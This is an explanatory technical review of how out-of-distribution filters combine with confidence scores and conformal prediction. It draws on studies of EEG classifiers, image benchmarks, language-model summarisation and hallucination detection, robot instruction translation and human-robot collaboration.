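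A developer can get most of the benefits of both approaches by using a loose hard filter to reject gross anomalies and a combined score on the inputs that pass. SIRC is a reasonable combined score if only ID data are available, because confidence still decides most ordinary cases. If the developer has recordings that contain the anomalies the system is likely to meet again, a learned estimate of *g* allows a rule closer to the optimal one. If that estimate is badly wrong, the hard filter still limits the damage, provided the filter uses a different score.

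## How much better is the pair than either layer alone?

The gain from using both layers depends on how many inputs are OOD and whether the filter can recognize them. In a test on brain recordings, half of them badly distorted, 69% of the predictions given were correct with the uncertainty layer alone, 81% with the filter alone, and 84% with both. In a test on everyday photographs with near-OOD inputs, adding a filter to the uncertainty layer lowered the average error rate only from 24.1% to 22.6%. Both tests date from 2026; most earlier work measured the two layers separately.

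### Distorted brain recordings

*OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments* (Bomatter and Gouk, 2026) studies electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. The main data set holds recordings of more than 2,300 people at Temple University Hospital. Neurologists had labelled the recordings normal or abnormal. Bomatter and Gouk cut them into two-second segments, with 19 channels and 100 measurements per second, and trained a classifier to predict the label.

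To create OOD inputs, they altered the test segments in five ways, each at three settings:

- They resampled the signal to 125, 150 or 200 measurements per second, which makes it look unusually smooth to a classifier that expects 100.
- They shuffled 10%, 50% or all of the channels, as if someone had plugged electrodes into the wrong sockets.
- They changed the reference point against which the voltages are measured.
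- They removed slow waves, below 2, 4 or 8 cycles per second.
- They removed fast waves, above 45, 30 or 15 cycles per second.

The patient's condition doesn't change, so all five are covariate shifts.

Bomatter and Gouk compared eight detectors. Four use the classifier's outputs: MSP, energy and two modified versions of these. The other four use a generative model trained on the same recordings without labels: raw likelihood, the typicality test, density-of-states estimation and Signal in the Noise (SITN), a goodness-of-fit test that Bomatter and Gouk developed with a colleague. The generative model turns random noise into EEG through many small steps. SITN reverses these steps to turn a recording into noise, then checks whether that noise follows the bell curve used in training.

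The table gives AUROCs for some of the settings.

| Change to the recording | MSP | Energy | Likelihood | SITN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resampled to 125 per second | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.95 |
| Resampled to 200 per second | 0.38 | 0.45 | 0.14 | 0.99 |
| Two channels swapped | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.61 | 0.75 |
| All channels shuffled | 0.53 | 0.39 | 0.82 | 0.94 |
| Slow waves below 2 cycles removed | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.60 |
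| Slow waves below 8 cycles removed | 0.45 | 0.68 | 0.37 | 0.87 |
| Fast waves above 15 cycles removed | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.02 | 0.99 |

MSP mostly performed close to chance. It did worse than chance on the severely resampled segments, because the classifier tended to be more confident about them than about ordinary ones. Raw likelihood failed as it does on images, because the generative model gave simpler signals higher likelihood, and removing fast waves makes a signal simpler.

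### What each layer contributed

For the combined system, Bomatter and Gouk used SITN as the filter and set its threshold on ordinary recordings, aiming for a 1% false-alarm rate. For the uncertainty layer, they converted MSP into a calibrated confidence by isotonic regression and withheld predictions with confidence below 60%. This cutoff is lenient, since guessing between two classes would be right about half the time. They tested the system on ordinary segments and on a mixture in which half the segments were copies resampled to 200 measurements per second.

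| Checks | Coverage, ordinary | Accuracy, ordinary | Coverage, mixed | Accuracy, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 80.5% | 100% | 67.5% |
| Uncertainty layer | 88.1% | 83.8% | 89.2% | 69.3% |
| Filter | 98.5% | 80.8% | 49.5% | 80.7% |
| Both | 86.9% | 84.1% | 43.7% | 84.1% |

Accuracy here is the share of accepted predictions that are correct, including those on distorted segments. The classifier labelled only about 54.5% of the distorted segments correctly, which is hardly better than guessing.

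The coverage figures also show how often each layer failed to reject distorted segments. The uncertainty layer accepted about 90% of them, slightly more than the 88% of ordinary segments it accepted, while the filter accepted about 0.5%. A coverage of 43.7% is better than it sounds, because the system should have rejected half the inputs.

Per 1,000 mixed segments, the system would make about 325 mistakes with no checks, 274 with the uncertainty layer, 96 with the filter and 70 with both. When added after the filter, the uncertainty layer would withhold 58 more predictions, about 26 of them wrong and 32 right. That is an error rate of 45%, compared with 19% for all predictions that passed the filter.

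On ordinary segments, the uncertainty layer provided nearly all the benefit. Which layer matters more therefore depends on the share of OOD inputs. The top and bottom rows of the next table are measured accuracies. The middle rows are calculated from the measured rates, assuming that only the share of distorted segments changes.

| Share of distorted segments | No checks | Uncertainty layer | Filter | Both |
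|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80.5% | 83.8% | 80.8% | 84.1% |
| 1% | 80.2% | 83.5% | 80.8% | 84.1% |
| 10% | 77.9% | 80.9% | 80.8% | 84.1% |
| 50% | 67.5% | 69.3% | 80.7% | 84.1% |

If 1% of segments were distorted, adding the filter to the uncertainty layer would raise accuracy by only 0.6 percentage points. At 10%, the two layers would be about equally accurate alone, and the pair would be three percentage points more accurate than either. A hospital with few faulty recordings would see little average benefit from the filter, but the filter would still protect it if someone changed the sampling rate for every patient.

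### How far the EEG result carries

The combined test used only the most severe resampling, which SITN detects almost perfectly. SITN's AUROC fell to 0.604 when Bomatter and Gouk removed waves below 2 cycles per second. This was a mild change because their ordinary data already lacked waves below 1 cycle per second. If the scores for ordinary and altered segments followed two bell curves of equal width, a filter with a 1% false-alarm rate would catch only 2% or 3% of these altered segments. This estimate is rough, since the same assumption predicts that the filter would catch 82% of the severely resampled segments, and it caught 99.5%. Still, the pair is unlikely to do much better than the uncertainty layer alone on such a mild change. The classifier may also perform better on mildly altered segments than on severely resampled ones, in which case missing them would do less harm.

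Detection results were similar on a second data set of 1,122 people whom neurologists had classified as healthy, mildly impaired or having dementia. SITN's AUROC on the mildest removal of slow waves was again about 0.61, slightly below the energy score's 0.64.

Bomatter and Gouk also sorted ordinary segments by each score and measured the classifier's accuracy at each level. Accuracy generally rose with MSP but dropped at the highest MSP values. An uncertainty layer would accept those overconfident predictions at any threshold. SITN's score was hardly related to accuracy, except that accuracy dropped among the most unusual 1% of segments.

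In a smaller experiment, nine people imagined moving their left or right hand, and the classifier and detectors learned from only one of them. SITN clearly separated the other eight from that person. The classifier did considerably worse on six of the eight, but on the other two it did better than on new recordings of the person it had learned from. MSP correctly ranked those two as the least unusual, but the person it ranked third was someone on whom the classifier's accuracy fell below chance. A pair with a strict filter would probably have rejected all eight people, including the two the classifier could have served, which is the problem that Guérin and colleagues described.

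### Measuring the pair on photographs

Li and colleagues proposed two measures for testing both layers on a mixture of ID and OOD images. The "DS" in the measures' names stands for double scoring, meaning one OOD score and one confidence score. Any prediction on an OOD image counts as an error.

DS-F1 looks for the single best pair of thresholds. It balances precision, the share of accepted predictions that are right, against recall, the share of all ID inputs that the system both accepts and labels correctly. The usual F1 formula then simplifies to:

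**F1 = 2 × correct accepted predictions / (accepted inputs + all ID inputs)**

DS-F1 is the highest value that any pair of thresholds achieves, multiplied here by 100.

F1 is a poor guide for a safety-critical system, as the invented example in the first section shows. With both layers, the system gave 870 predictions for 1,000 ID inputs, and 830 were right, for an F1 of 1,660 / 1,870, or 88.8. With the filter alone, it gave 980 predictions, and 885 were right, for an F1 of 89.4. The filter alone scores higher even though its selective risk is 9.7%, compared with 4.6% for both layers. In general, accepting another group of inputs raises F1 if the share of right predictions in that group is more than half the current F1. For example, when F1 is about 90, accepting predictions that are right only 46% of the time raises it.

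DS-AURC averages selective risk over coverage levels from 0% to 100%, where coverage counts only ID inputs. At each level, it uses the lowest selective risk that any pair of thresholds achieves. This average is the area under the risk-coverage curve, and lower is better. Li and colleagues multiply it by 1,000, so a reported score of 241 means an average selective risk of 24.1%.

They tested an ImageNet classifier that labelled 81.8% of ordinary test images correctly. MSP was the confidence score, and the best partner overall was the Mahalanobis score:

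| Score | Near-OOD area | Far-OOD area | Near-OOD F1 | Far-OOD F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP alone | 241 | 98 | 70.55 | 79.05 |
| Mahalanobis alone | 252 | 99 | 68.60 | 78.12 |
| Both | 226 | 77 | 70.56 | 79.26 |

Compared with MSP alone, the pair reduced the area by 6% on near-OOD images and 21% on far-OOD images. SIRC and the plug-in estimators did slightly worse than MSP alone here. F1 hardly changed, partly because it rewards accepting doubtful predictions.

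On CIFAR-100, the best pairings reduced the area from 203 to 196 on near-OOD images and from 368 to 313 on far-OOD images. The best far-OOD pairing used Gram, a detector that compares correlations among a network's internal activations with those seen in training. Gram alone had the worst area of all the detectors, at 549, so a developer who picked the best filter and the best confidence score separately would not have tried it.

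### Are near and far scores comparable?

MSP's F1 is 71 on near-OOD images and 79 on far-OOD images. This gap isn't a reliable measure of how much harder near-OOD inputs are, because F1 also falls as the number of OOD images rises. One of the two near-OOD sets, SSB-hard, has 49,000 images, far more than the other, NINCO, which has 5,879, or any of the far-OOD sets.

A rule that accepted every image would score 64.87 on the near-OOD sets and 73.50 on the far-OOD sets, a gap of 8.6 points. MSP's gap is 8.5 points, so nearly all of it comes from the number of images. On CIFAR-100, MSP scores higher on near-OOD images, with an F1 of 67 compared with 57 on far-OOD images. Set size is the likelier explanation here too, because MSP separates the two groups from ordinary images about equally well, with AUROCs of 0.81 and 0.79. Li and colleagues suggest that research has concentrated on far-OOD benchmarks,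 but that would hardly make far-OOD scores lower.

The areas have the same problem, so one can't compare 241 with 98 either. A fairer measure is the share of the possible improvement that the second score achieved. For the CIFAR-100 classifier, the area on ID images alone was about 62, which is roughly what a perfect filter would leave. The best pairing closed about 4% of the gap between MSP's area and that figure on near-OOD images, and about 18% on far-OOD images. The pair does help more on far-OOD images, but most of the risk from accepted OOD images remains in both cases.

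### Can the pair lose?

On these two measures, the best pair of thresholds can't do worse than the best single threshold, because Li and colleagues choose both on the same images they use for the final score. DS-AURC particularly favors the pair because it allows a different pair of thresholds at every coverage level. Li and colleagues also helped the detectors by tuning their settings on validation images that included OOD examples.

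The weakest detectors give some idea of how much of the gain comes from this search. GradNorm, one of the weakest, was so poor on ImageNet that, used alone, it got its best F1 by accepting nearly everything. Pairing it with MSP still improved the near-OOD area slightly, from 241.4 to 240.8. The Mahalanobis score's improvement of 15 is far larger, so it probably reflects real information about the images, but it is still an upper limit on what a developer could achieve without knowing the best thresholds in advance.

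Their system accepts an image only if it passes both thresholds, so swapping the roles of the two scores can't change the best result. Yet they report a near-OOD F1 of 67 on CIFAR-100 with ViM as the OOD score and MSP as the confidence score, and 47 with the roles swapped. The lower figure must come from how they computed it, perhaps from the range of thresholds searched, so it doesn't support their conclusion that OOD detectors make bad confidence scores.

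A developer has to choose thresholds before the real anomalies arrive. Li and colleagues simulated this with a CIFAR-100 classifier, choosing thresholds with CIFAR-10 as the OOD data and then testing them with MNIST digits. They computed the OOD score with ReAct, which caps unusually large activations before the classifier computes its outputs.

| Layers used | F1 on CIFAR-10 | F1 on MNIST, same thresholds | F1 on MNIST, best thresholds |
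|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty layer (MSP) | 31.5 | 24.4 | 27.2 |
| Filter (ReAct) | 31.7 | 24.9 | 30.3 |
| Both | 33.2 | 26.0 | 31.9 |

The pair still came first when the OOD data changed, but by only 1.1 points over the filter alone. Better thresholds would have added 5.9 points. A filter alone with the right threshold, at 30.3, would have beaten the pair with the wrong ones.

The uncertainty layer was the main problem. The best MSP threshold for the pair was 0.927 with CIFAR-10, but with MNIST it was only 0.371, which made the layer very lenient. The thresholds chosen on CIFAR-10 made it withhold many good predictions on ordinary photographs.

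These results come from one network and one change of OOD data, so they can't show how often the pair would keep its lead. The mix of inputs also wasn't normal, since OOD images must have outnumbered ordinary ones by more than two to one in both tests. Otherwise, accepting everything would have scored higher than the best thresholds did. With few OOD inputs, the best thresholds could be quite different.

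### Is better training worth more than a second score?

Li and colleagues also developed a training recipe, SURE+, to improve both kinds of score at once. It blends pairs of training images and their labels, and mixes other images with textures, to make the network's predictions steadier. It also optimizes for weights that can change slightly with little effect on the training error. The final network uses a running average of the weights from training.

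The table shows areas for CIFAR-100, choosing the best second score separately for near-OOD and far-OOD images:

| Training and scores | Near-OOD area | Far-OOD area |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, MSP alone | 202 | 368 |
| Ordinary, MSP and a second score | 196 | 313 |
| SURE+, MSP alone | 173 | 314 |
| SURE+, MSP and a second score | 169 | 253 |

On near-OOD images, better training reduced the area by 29, while adding a second score reduced it by 6. On far-OOD images, each helped by about the same amount, and using both helped more than either alone. Part of the benefit comes from fewer ordinary mistakes, since SURE+ raised accuracy from 77.3% to 81.7%.

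Adding the second score also helped more with a stronger network. Li and colleagues fine-tuned DINOv3, a large pretrained image network, on ImageNet. With ordinary fine-tuning, adding ReAct to MSP reduced the near-OOD area from 168 to 146, or 13%, about twice the relative gain on the older ImageNet classifier. SURE+ with ReAct reached 145, and another recipe, PixMix, reached 140 when paired with the Mahalanobis score. The small near-OOD gains in the earlier tests may therefore partly reflect weak features, and a developer should measure the gain again after changing the network.

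### Language models

Text-generating systems can use the same two kinds of score. *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models* (Ren, Luo and colleagues, 2022) combines them for selective generation, which means showing a text only if it is likely to be good. Its uncertainty score is perplexity, which is low when the model gives high probability to the words it writes. Its OOD score is a relative Mahalanobis distance, which is the distance from the features of the training text minus the distance from the features of general web text. The subtraction keeps the score from rising merely because a text is unusual in every respect.

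In one study, a model trained to summarize BBC news articles was tested on articles from other publishers, online stories and chat conversations. For some CNN articles, its whole summary was "All images are copyrighted". Perplexity separated CNN and Daily Mail articles from BBC articles with an AUROC of 0.42, which means the model tended to be more confident on articles from the unfamiliar publishers. The relative distance, computed from the summaries, reached 0.96.

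Ren and colleagues combined the scores by ranking all the test inputs on each score and adding the two percentile ranks. A summary at the 30th percentile for perplexity and the 90th for distance would get 120. Like the weighted sum, this rule lets one score offset the other. The ranks also depend on which other inputs are in the test set, so a deployed system would need a fixed reference set.

People then rated 400 summaries, 100 from each of four sources, on a scale from 1 to 5. The table shows how well each score's ordering agreed with the ratings, measured by Kendall's τ, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for none.

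| Score | BBC only | All four sources |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.256 | 0.300 |
| Relative distance | 0.053 | 0.385 |
| Sum of ranks | 0.250 | 0.415 |

As in the EEG study, the OOD score was nearly useless for judging familiar inputs but was the better single score on the mixture. The sum's lead over distance alone is small for a sample of 400 summaries, so it could be partly due to chance.

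The sum helped more in English-to-French translation, where Ren and colleagues used an automatic quality measure. On the mixture, agreement with that measure was 0.286 for perplexity, 0.195 for distance and 0.361 for the sum. The distance failed to flag legal texts as OOD, but this did no harm because the model translated them better than any other unfamiliar material.

In *Token-Level Density-Based Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Eliciting Truthfulness of Large Language Models*, Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues (2025) tested two later open language models, Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) and Gemma 2 (9 billion). They found that withholding responses based on a single distance, computed from the average of a response's features, was usually no better than withholding them at random. Their replacement measures the distance of each token (a word or part of a word) from tokens in good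 responses, then averages those distances. It does this at every layer of the network and learns from rated responses how to weight the layers.

Each method's score runs from 0, for withholding responses at random, to 1, for withholding the worst responses first. On MMLU, which has multiple-choice exam questions, Llama scored 0.50 with the learned distance, 0.41 with the probability of the response, and 0.82 with both. On TriviaQA, which has general-knowledge questions, the scores in the same order were 0.39, 0.69 and 0.70, so adding the distance to the probability raised the score by only 0.01.

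The learned combination also transferred badly. On TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, it scored 0.35 when Vazhentsev and colleagues trained it on that data set and 0.12 when they trained it on others. Response probability alone scored 0.28. A hybrid score that combined the two measures after the distance had been learned fell less, from 0.31 to 0.28. As with the thresholds for photographs, a combination tuned on one kind of input can perform worse than a single score on another.

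The most recent comparison is less favourable to distances. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (Agnimo, Korba and colleagues, 2026) tested 46 scores for detecting hallucinations on four tasks with three small, older language models. The hallucinations included claims that the supplied text doesn't support and answers about things that don't exist. The ordinary and relative Mahalanobis distances were each among the five worst scores in 10 of the 12 combinations of task and model.

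Agnimo and colleagues suggest that a hallucinated response needn't look unusual, because the same model produced it. They also fitted each distance to training examples from the task they were testing, so the inputs were familiar. Their result therefore agrees with the near-zero figure for BBC summaries, but it doesn't show how a distance would perform when some inputs are unfamiliar. Results also transferred poorly between tasks. For a given model, the ranking of the 46 scores on one task was almost unrelated to their ranking on another (average τ of about 0.1).

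## Do statistical guarantees survive when a filter stands in front?

A statistical guarantee for in-distribution inputs can still hold after a developer adds a filter, but the developer usually has to recalibrate the uncertainty layer on the inputs that the filter accepts. The guarantee doesn't cover out-of-distribution inputs that get past the filter, and those that resemble the training data often do.

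### Prediction sets and exchangeability

Conformal prediction, which can set a filter's threshold, can also produce a set of labels that contains the right one with a chosen probability. The developer first needs a score *s*(*x*, *y*) for how badly label *y* fits input *x*, such as 1 minus the probability that the classifier gives *y*. They compute it for the true label of each held-out ID input. To include the true label with a probability of 1 − α, they then choose a threshold *q* from these scores by the same rule as for a filter. The prediction set for a new input contains every label that scores no more than *q*:

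***C*(*x*) = {*y* : *s*(*x*, *y*) ≤ *q*}**

With 999 calibration inputs and a target of 95%, *q* is the 950th smallest score. If that score is 0.90, the set includes every label with a probability of at least 10%. A clear scan with 97% on one condition gets one label, and an ambiguous scan with 55%, 30% and 15% on three conditions gets all three. For numerical predictions, the same method gives an interval.

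Set coverage is the share of sets that contain the true label. The coverage guarantee relies on the same ranking argument as the filter's threshold, so it holds only if the new input and its label are exchangeable with the calibration pairs.

Without exchangeability, the coverage of prediction sets can fall far below its target. *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026) tests five models that predict chronic kidney disease, with a coverage target of 90%. Four met the target on test patients from the original data set. On patients from a different data set, coverage was below 30% for all five, even though there are only two possible labels.

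Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis (2026), in *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift*, found a similar drop on seven engineering data sets. For example, they trained models on concrete up to 28 days old and tested them on older concrete, or trained them on a power plant's cooler hours and tested them on its hottest. When the test conditions matched the training conditions, conformal intervals with a 95% coverage target reached at least 94.6% on every data set. Under the hardest shifts, average coverage was between 40% and 75% for the 11 methods, conformal and otherwise, that always gave an interval.

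### How a filter changes the population

A filter helps by removing inputs that break exchangeability. But it also rejects some ID inputs, and these are not a random sample. Suppose 1,000 ID scans arrive, and the filter rejects the 100 most unusual ones. The classifier spreads its probability widely on those scans, so their prediction sets are large and always contain the true label. These counts are invented:

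| | ID scans | Sets with the true label | Set coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter accepts | 900 | 850 | 94.4% |
| Filter rejects | 100 | 100 | 100% |
| Total | 1,000 | 950 | 95% |

The 95% guarantee applies to ID scans as a whole, not to the subset the system uses. An uncertainty layer can lower coverage in that subset further. If it withholds the 300 least confident predictions, and 297 of their sets contain the true label, 553 of the remaining 600 sets contain it, or 92.2%.

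The change can also go the other way. If the classifier is confidently wrong about the unusual scans, rejecting them raises set coverage among the rest. A developer can't tell which will happen from the overall figure, but can limit the damage. If the system accepts a share *a* of ID inputs, then:

**share of accepted sets without the true label ≤ α / *a***

With a 95% target, a filter that accepts 95% of ID inputs can lower set coverage to 94.7% at worst. If the filter and the uncertainty layer together accept 60%, coverage could fall as low as 91.7%. The filter alone is therefore rarely a serious problem for ID inputs, but a strict uncertainty layer can be.

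The effect is largest when a system acts on only a few inputs. *Confidence on the Focal* (Jin and Ren, 2024) cites an example from drug discovery, where chemists might follow up only the compounds whose prediction set contains the single label "active". More than 30% of those sets were wrong, although the target error rate was 1% over all compounds. If the overall error rate was in fact 1%, those sets can have covered at most about one in thirty of all the compounds.

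### Calibrating on accepted inputs

The guarantee can be restored by sending the calibration inputs through the same checks and computing *q* only from those that pass. In the invented example, if 899 of 999 calibration scans pass the filter, *q* becomes the 855th smallest of their 899 scores. The accepted calibration scans and an accepted new scan went through the same selection, so they are exchangeable again, and the 95% guarantee now applies to accepted ID scans. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) gives this as the general remedy for selection.

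The argument may not hold if the developer also uses the calibration data to set the filter's threshold, because the calibration inputs then help to determine the threshold while the new input does not. Xu, Guo and Wei (2025), in *Selective Conformal Risk Control*, prove that exchangeability still holds if the selection rule treats the calibration inputs and the new input alike. Their method recomputes the acceptance threshold for each new input, with that input included. A faster version reuses one threshold and gives a guarantee that holds with high probability over calibration sets. On two benchmark data sets, both versions met their targets, with nearly identical results. A developer can also avoid the problem by setting the threshold on separate ID data.

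When a selection rule depends on a whole batch, such as "follow up the ten most promising compounds", Jin and Ren keep a calibration input only if the rule would still make the same kind of selection with that input in the new input's place.

*Learn then Test* (2021) sets both thresholds together. It tries a grid of threshold pairs on ID calibration data and keeps those for which a statistical test, corrected for the number of pairs tried, rules out that either error rate is above its limit. On CIFAR-10, the limits were a 5% false-alarm rate and, among accepted images, 1% of prediction sets missing the true label, with a 90% probability that both limits held. The best version of the procedure broke a limit in about 10% of random data splits, which is the rate the guarantee allows. The filter also rejected more than 99% of shrunken ImageNet photographs, though the guarantee does not cover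 this. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) includes code for a simpler version with limits of 5% and 10%.

Calibrating on accepted inputs uses up data. A 95% target requires at least 19 accepted calibration inputs, and a 99.99% target requires 9,999.

This repair does not help with accepted OOD inputs. In the invented hospital from the first section, the filter accepted 850 ID scans and 20 scans of an unknown disease. With 95% coverage on the ID scans, the prediction sets would contain the right label for about 808 of them. No set can contain the name of the unknown disease, so coverage over all 870 accepted scans would be 92.8%. With ten times as many unknown-disease scans, it would be 77%.

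Even when every input has a correct label, coverage can be good on average but poor for some groups of inputs. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (2026) mixes 10% distorted images into ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs. Standard conformal sets still had 90% coverage overall, but less on the kind of images the classifier often got wrong.

### Reweighting the calibration data

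If a hospital replaces all its scanners, a filter that rejects every new scan is useless. Weighted conformal prediction, which Ryan Tibshirani and colleagues introduced in 2019, instead gives more influence to calibration inputs that resemble the new population. Each input is weighted by *w*(*x*) = *p*_new(*x*)/*p*_cal(*x*), how much more common such inputs are now than in the calibration data. A developer can estimate this ratio by training a classifier to tell recent inputs from calibration inputs, the same method that can estimate the likelihood ratio *g*.

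*Sketched Calibration for Conformal Prediction under Covariate Shift* (2026) sets out the procedure. Each calibration input *x*ᵢ receives a share of the total weight, which also includes the weight of the new input *x*:

**shareᵢ = *w*(*x*ᵢ) / (Σⱼ *w*(*x*ⱼ) + *w*(*x*))**

The threshold *q* is the smallest score for which the shares of calibration inputs scoring *q* or less add up to at least 1 − α. If all the calibration shares add up to less than 1 − α, no such score exists, and the method in effect abstains, because the set has to contain every possible label.

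Suppose 999 calibration weights average 1, and the target is 95%. A new scan with a weight of 1 takes 0.1% of the total, which changes almost nothing. A scan with a weight of 100 takes 9.1%, which leaves 90.9% for the calibration scans. That is below the target, so the method abstains, as it does for any weight above about 53. Weighted conformal prediction therefore has a kind of built-in filter that rejects inputs the calibration data hardly represent.

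The guarantee is exact if the weights are correct and the shift is purely a covariate shift. In practice, the weights are estimates, and a few calibration inputs may hold most of the weight. The effective sample size measures this concentration. It equals 1/Σ shareᵢ², where shareᵢ is input i's fraction of the total calibration weight. If 10 of 1,000 calibration scans hold 90% of the weight, the effective sample size is about 12.

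Laghuvarapu, Deb and Sun (2026), in *KMM-CP*, tested a remedy that again puts a filter in front. It drops the new inputs that the calibration data don't represent, then computes capped weights for the rest. They predicted properties of molecules, such as toxicity, and used the 15% of molecules most unlike the average as the test set. Over five tasks, the gap between target and actual set coverage averaged 24 percentage points without weights, 11 with capped weights, and 6 when the method also dropped half the test molecules. Part of the last improvement may come from scoring the method only on the half it kept. Even with the filter, the gap was 21 points on one task, predicting whether a molecule crosses from the blood into the brain.

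Under the hardest shifts tested by Lawal and colleagues, a weighted method abstained, giving no usable interval, on 85% of test points on average, and on 98% in the five data sets whose test conditions lay entirely outside the training range. Knowing the exact weights didn't reduce abstention, because the cause was the small effective sample size. Set coverage was generally close to the target for the remaining points, but it was only 67% for the few concrete samples.

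Abstaining is a reasonable response to concrete of an unfamiliar age, but an input that looks familiar and has a different correct answer is harder to handle. One of Lawal and colleagues' data sets comes from a low-cost air-quality sensor, with training data from before December and test data from the winter that followed. Each measurement fell outside its training range at no more than 1.6% of the test points, but the cold and the ageing of the sensor had changed the relation between its readings and the true carbon monoxide level. Reweighting the readings can't correct that change, and a filter that looks only at the readings could easily miss it. An unknown disease creates the same difficulty, because its scans may get ordinary weights and no weighting of known diseases will put the right label in the prediction set.

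### Translating instructions into temporal logic

*SCP-NL2TL* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) formally analyzes a filter followed by a calibrated second layer. The system translates written instructions for a robot into temporal logic, a formal language for statements such as "whenever A happens, B must follow within 12 to 50 time units". A planner then carries out the resulting formula, so one that is grammatical but wrong could make the robot do the wrong thing.

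The filter works on the instruction alone. It turns the text into a vector, measures the average distance to the nearest instructions in a reference set, and computes a conformal p-value. If the p-value is below δ, the system rejects the instruction before translating it.

The second layer scores the translation in two ways. One language model translates the formula back into English, and another compares the result with the original instruction. The system also translates the instruction five times and checks how many of the formulas are equivalent. It averages the two scores and accepts the formula if the average is at most a threshold τ.

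To choose τ, Wang and colleagues use *n* translations that they already know to be right or wrong. They take the largest τ for which:

**(accepted wrong translations + 1) / (*n* + 1) ≤ α**

With 200 translations and a limit of 10%, the threshold may let through at most 19 wrong ones. Their first theorem says that if the new translation is exchangeable with the calibration translations, then:

**P(the system accepts the translation and it is wrong) ≤ α**

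The second theorem says that if the new instruction is exchangeable with those used to calibrate the filter, then:

**P(the filter rejects the instruction) ≤ δ**

The first theorem limits joint risk, the share of all instructions that lead to an accepted mistake. Adding a filter can't raise this share for in-distribution instructions, because rejecting an instruction never creates an accepted mistake. Joint risk therefore needs no recalibration, unlike set coverage among accepted inputs.

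However, selective risk can be high even when joint risk is low. For one language, Signal Temporal Logic, the translator was wrong about 48% of the time. With a joint-risk limit of 10%, the second layer accepted 35% of translations. If the joint risk reached that limit, about 29% of the accepted translations were wrong. That is much better than 48% but far too high for a robot that acts on each translation without further checks.

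The limit held well, with joint risk averaging 6.9% on simple instructions, 9.7% on medium ones and 9.4% on complex ones. When Wang and colleagues instead chose the threshold by the usual rule for set coverage, joint risk was 33% to 37%. A guarantee that a set contains the right answer therefore cannot replace a guarantee about the single answer a system acts on.

Both theorems assume exchangeability, so neither limits the risk from unfamiliar instructions. Wang and colleagues say that the filter replaces the assumption of no shift with "the weaker assumption that significant shifts are detected". To see what this means, suppose a share ρ of instructions comes from a different distribution, and the filter's miss rate on them is *m*. In the worst case, the system accepts and mistranslates every instruction that the filter misses, so:

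**joint risk ≤ (1 − ρ) α + ρ *m***

With α and ρ both at 10%, the bound is 19% without a filter, 12% with a miss rate of 30%, and 15% with a miss rate of 60%. The new assumption is weaker because it allows shifted inputs, as long as the filter stops most of those that would cause errors. But the developer can test this assumption only on examples of shift.

Wang and colleagues did so by calibrating the system on instructions of one difficulty and testing it on another, with a joint-risk limit of 10%:

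| Calibrated on | Tested on | Joint risk, no filter | Joint risk, with filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | Simple | 10.9% | 2.6% |
| Complex | Simple | 10.9% | 2.6% |
| Simple | Medium | 6.4% | 5.6% |
| Complex | Medium | 15.1% | 15.1% |
| Simple | Complex | 8.3% | 6.2% |
| Medium | Complex | 12.3% | 7.6% |

The filter reduced the risk in five cases. It failed completely in the case with the highest risk, because medium instructions look like ordinary members of the complex group. As in other near-OOD cases, the shift raised the error rate without making the inputs look unusual.

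The absolute figures in this test are less reliable than the comparison. Even with no change in difficulty, joint risk without the filter was 12.5% on medium instructions and 13.7% on complex ones, above both the 10% limit and the earlier results. The theorem limits only the average risk, so the risk for an individual calibration set may be higher. But these figures are averages over 100 random splits, so the conditions must have differed in some way from those of the main test.

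### A robot that works beside people

Thumm, Frei and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees*, built a complete system with a filter, conformal sets and a fallback. A robot arm shares a workspace with a person and must stop before it can hit them. The system processes camera images in five steps:

1. A neural network finds 13 of the person's joints in images from two cameras and estimates how uncertain each position is. The system combines the two views into a three-dimensional pose.
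2. An OOD monitor checks the camera image, and another checks the recent sequence of poses. Both use gradients, which measure how a network's output would respond to small changes in its weights.
3. A second network takes the last 50 poses, or two seconds of movement, and predicts the next 10, or 0.4 seconds.
4. Conformal prediction puts a sphere around each predicted joint position.
5. A program called SARA shield approves a robot movement only if the robot can complete it and come to a stop without entering the space that the person might occupy. Otherwise, the robot continues with the last approved plan, which ends in a stop.

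The conformal score is the distance between the predicted and true position of a joint, divided by the spread the network estimates. If the calibrated threshold is 5 and the network estimates a spread of 2 centimetres, the sphere's radius is 10 centimetres. Each sphere should contain the true joint position 99.99% of the time. The spheres' median volume was 7.6 times smaller than under the standard industrial assumption that a person may move at 2 metres per second in any direction.

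The filter causes a problem here because each prediction needs 50 good poses. If the filter has a false-alarm rate of 5% and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in 50 frames is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or 92.3%, so the robot would rarely have a valid prediction. Real false alarms come in runs, so the loss is smaller. In the experiments, the false-alarm rate was about 10%. Independent errors at that rate would invalidate 99.5% of the 50-pose histories, but only 16.6% contained a rejected pose.

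Thumm and colleagues reduce the loss by replacing a rejected pose with the pose the system had predicted for that moment. The system accepts a new motion prediction if the last three poses came from real images and the motion monitor raises no alarm. Otherwise, it keeps using the previous prediction, which covers one less frame each time. This cut the share of invalid histories from 16.6% to 12.6% but increased the average position error by 1.9%.

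The conformal guarantee doesn't cover these reused predictions, because the calibration data contained none. Thumm and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that an earlier prediction is still more likely to resemble the calibration data than an OOD pose is. That is plausible for a brief false alarm but less convincing if the person has just done something unexpected, since the earlier prediction would not include it.

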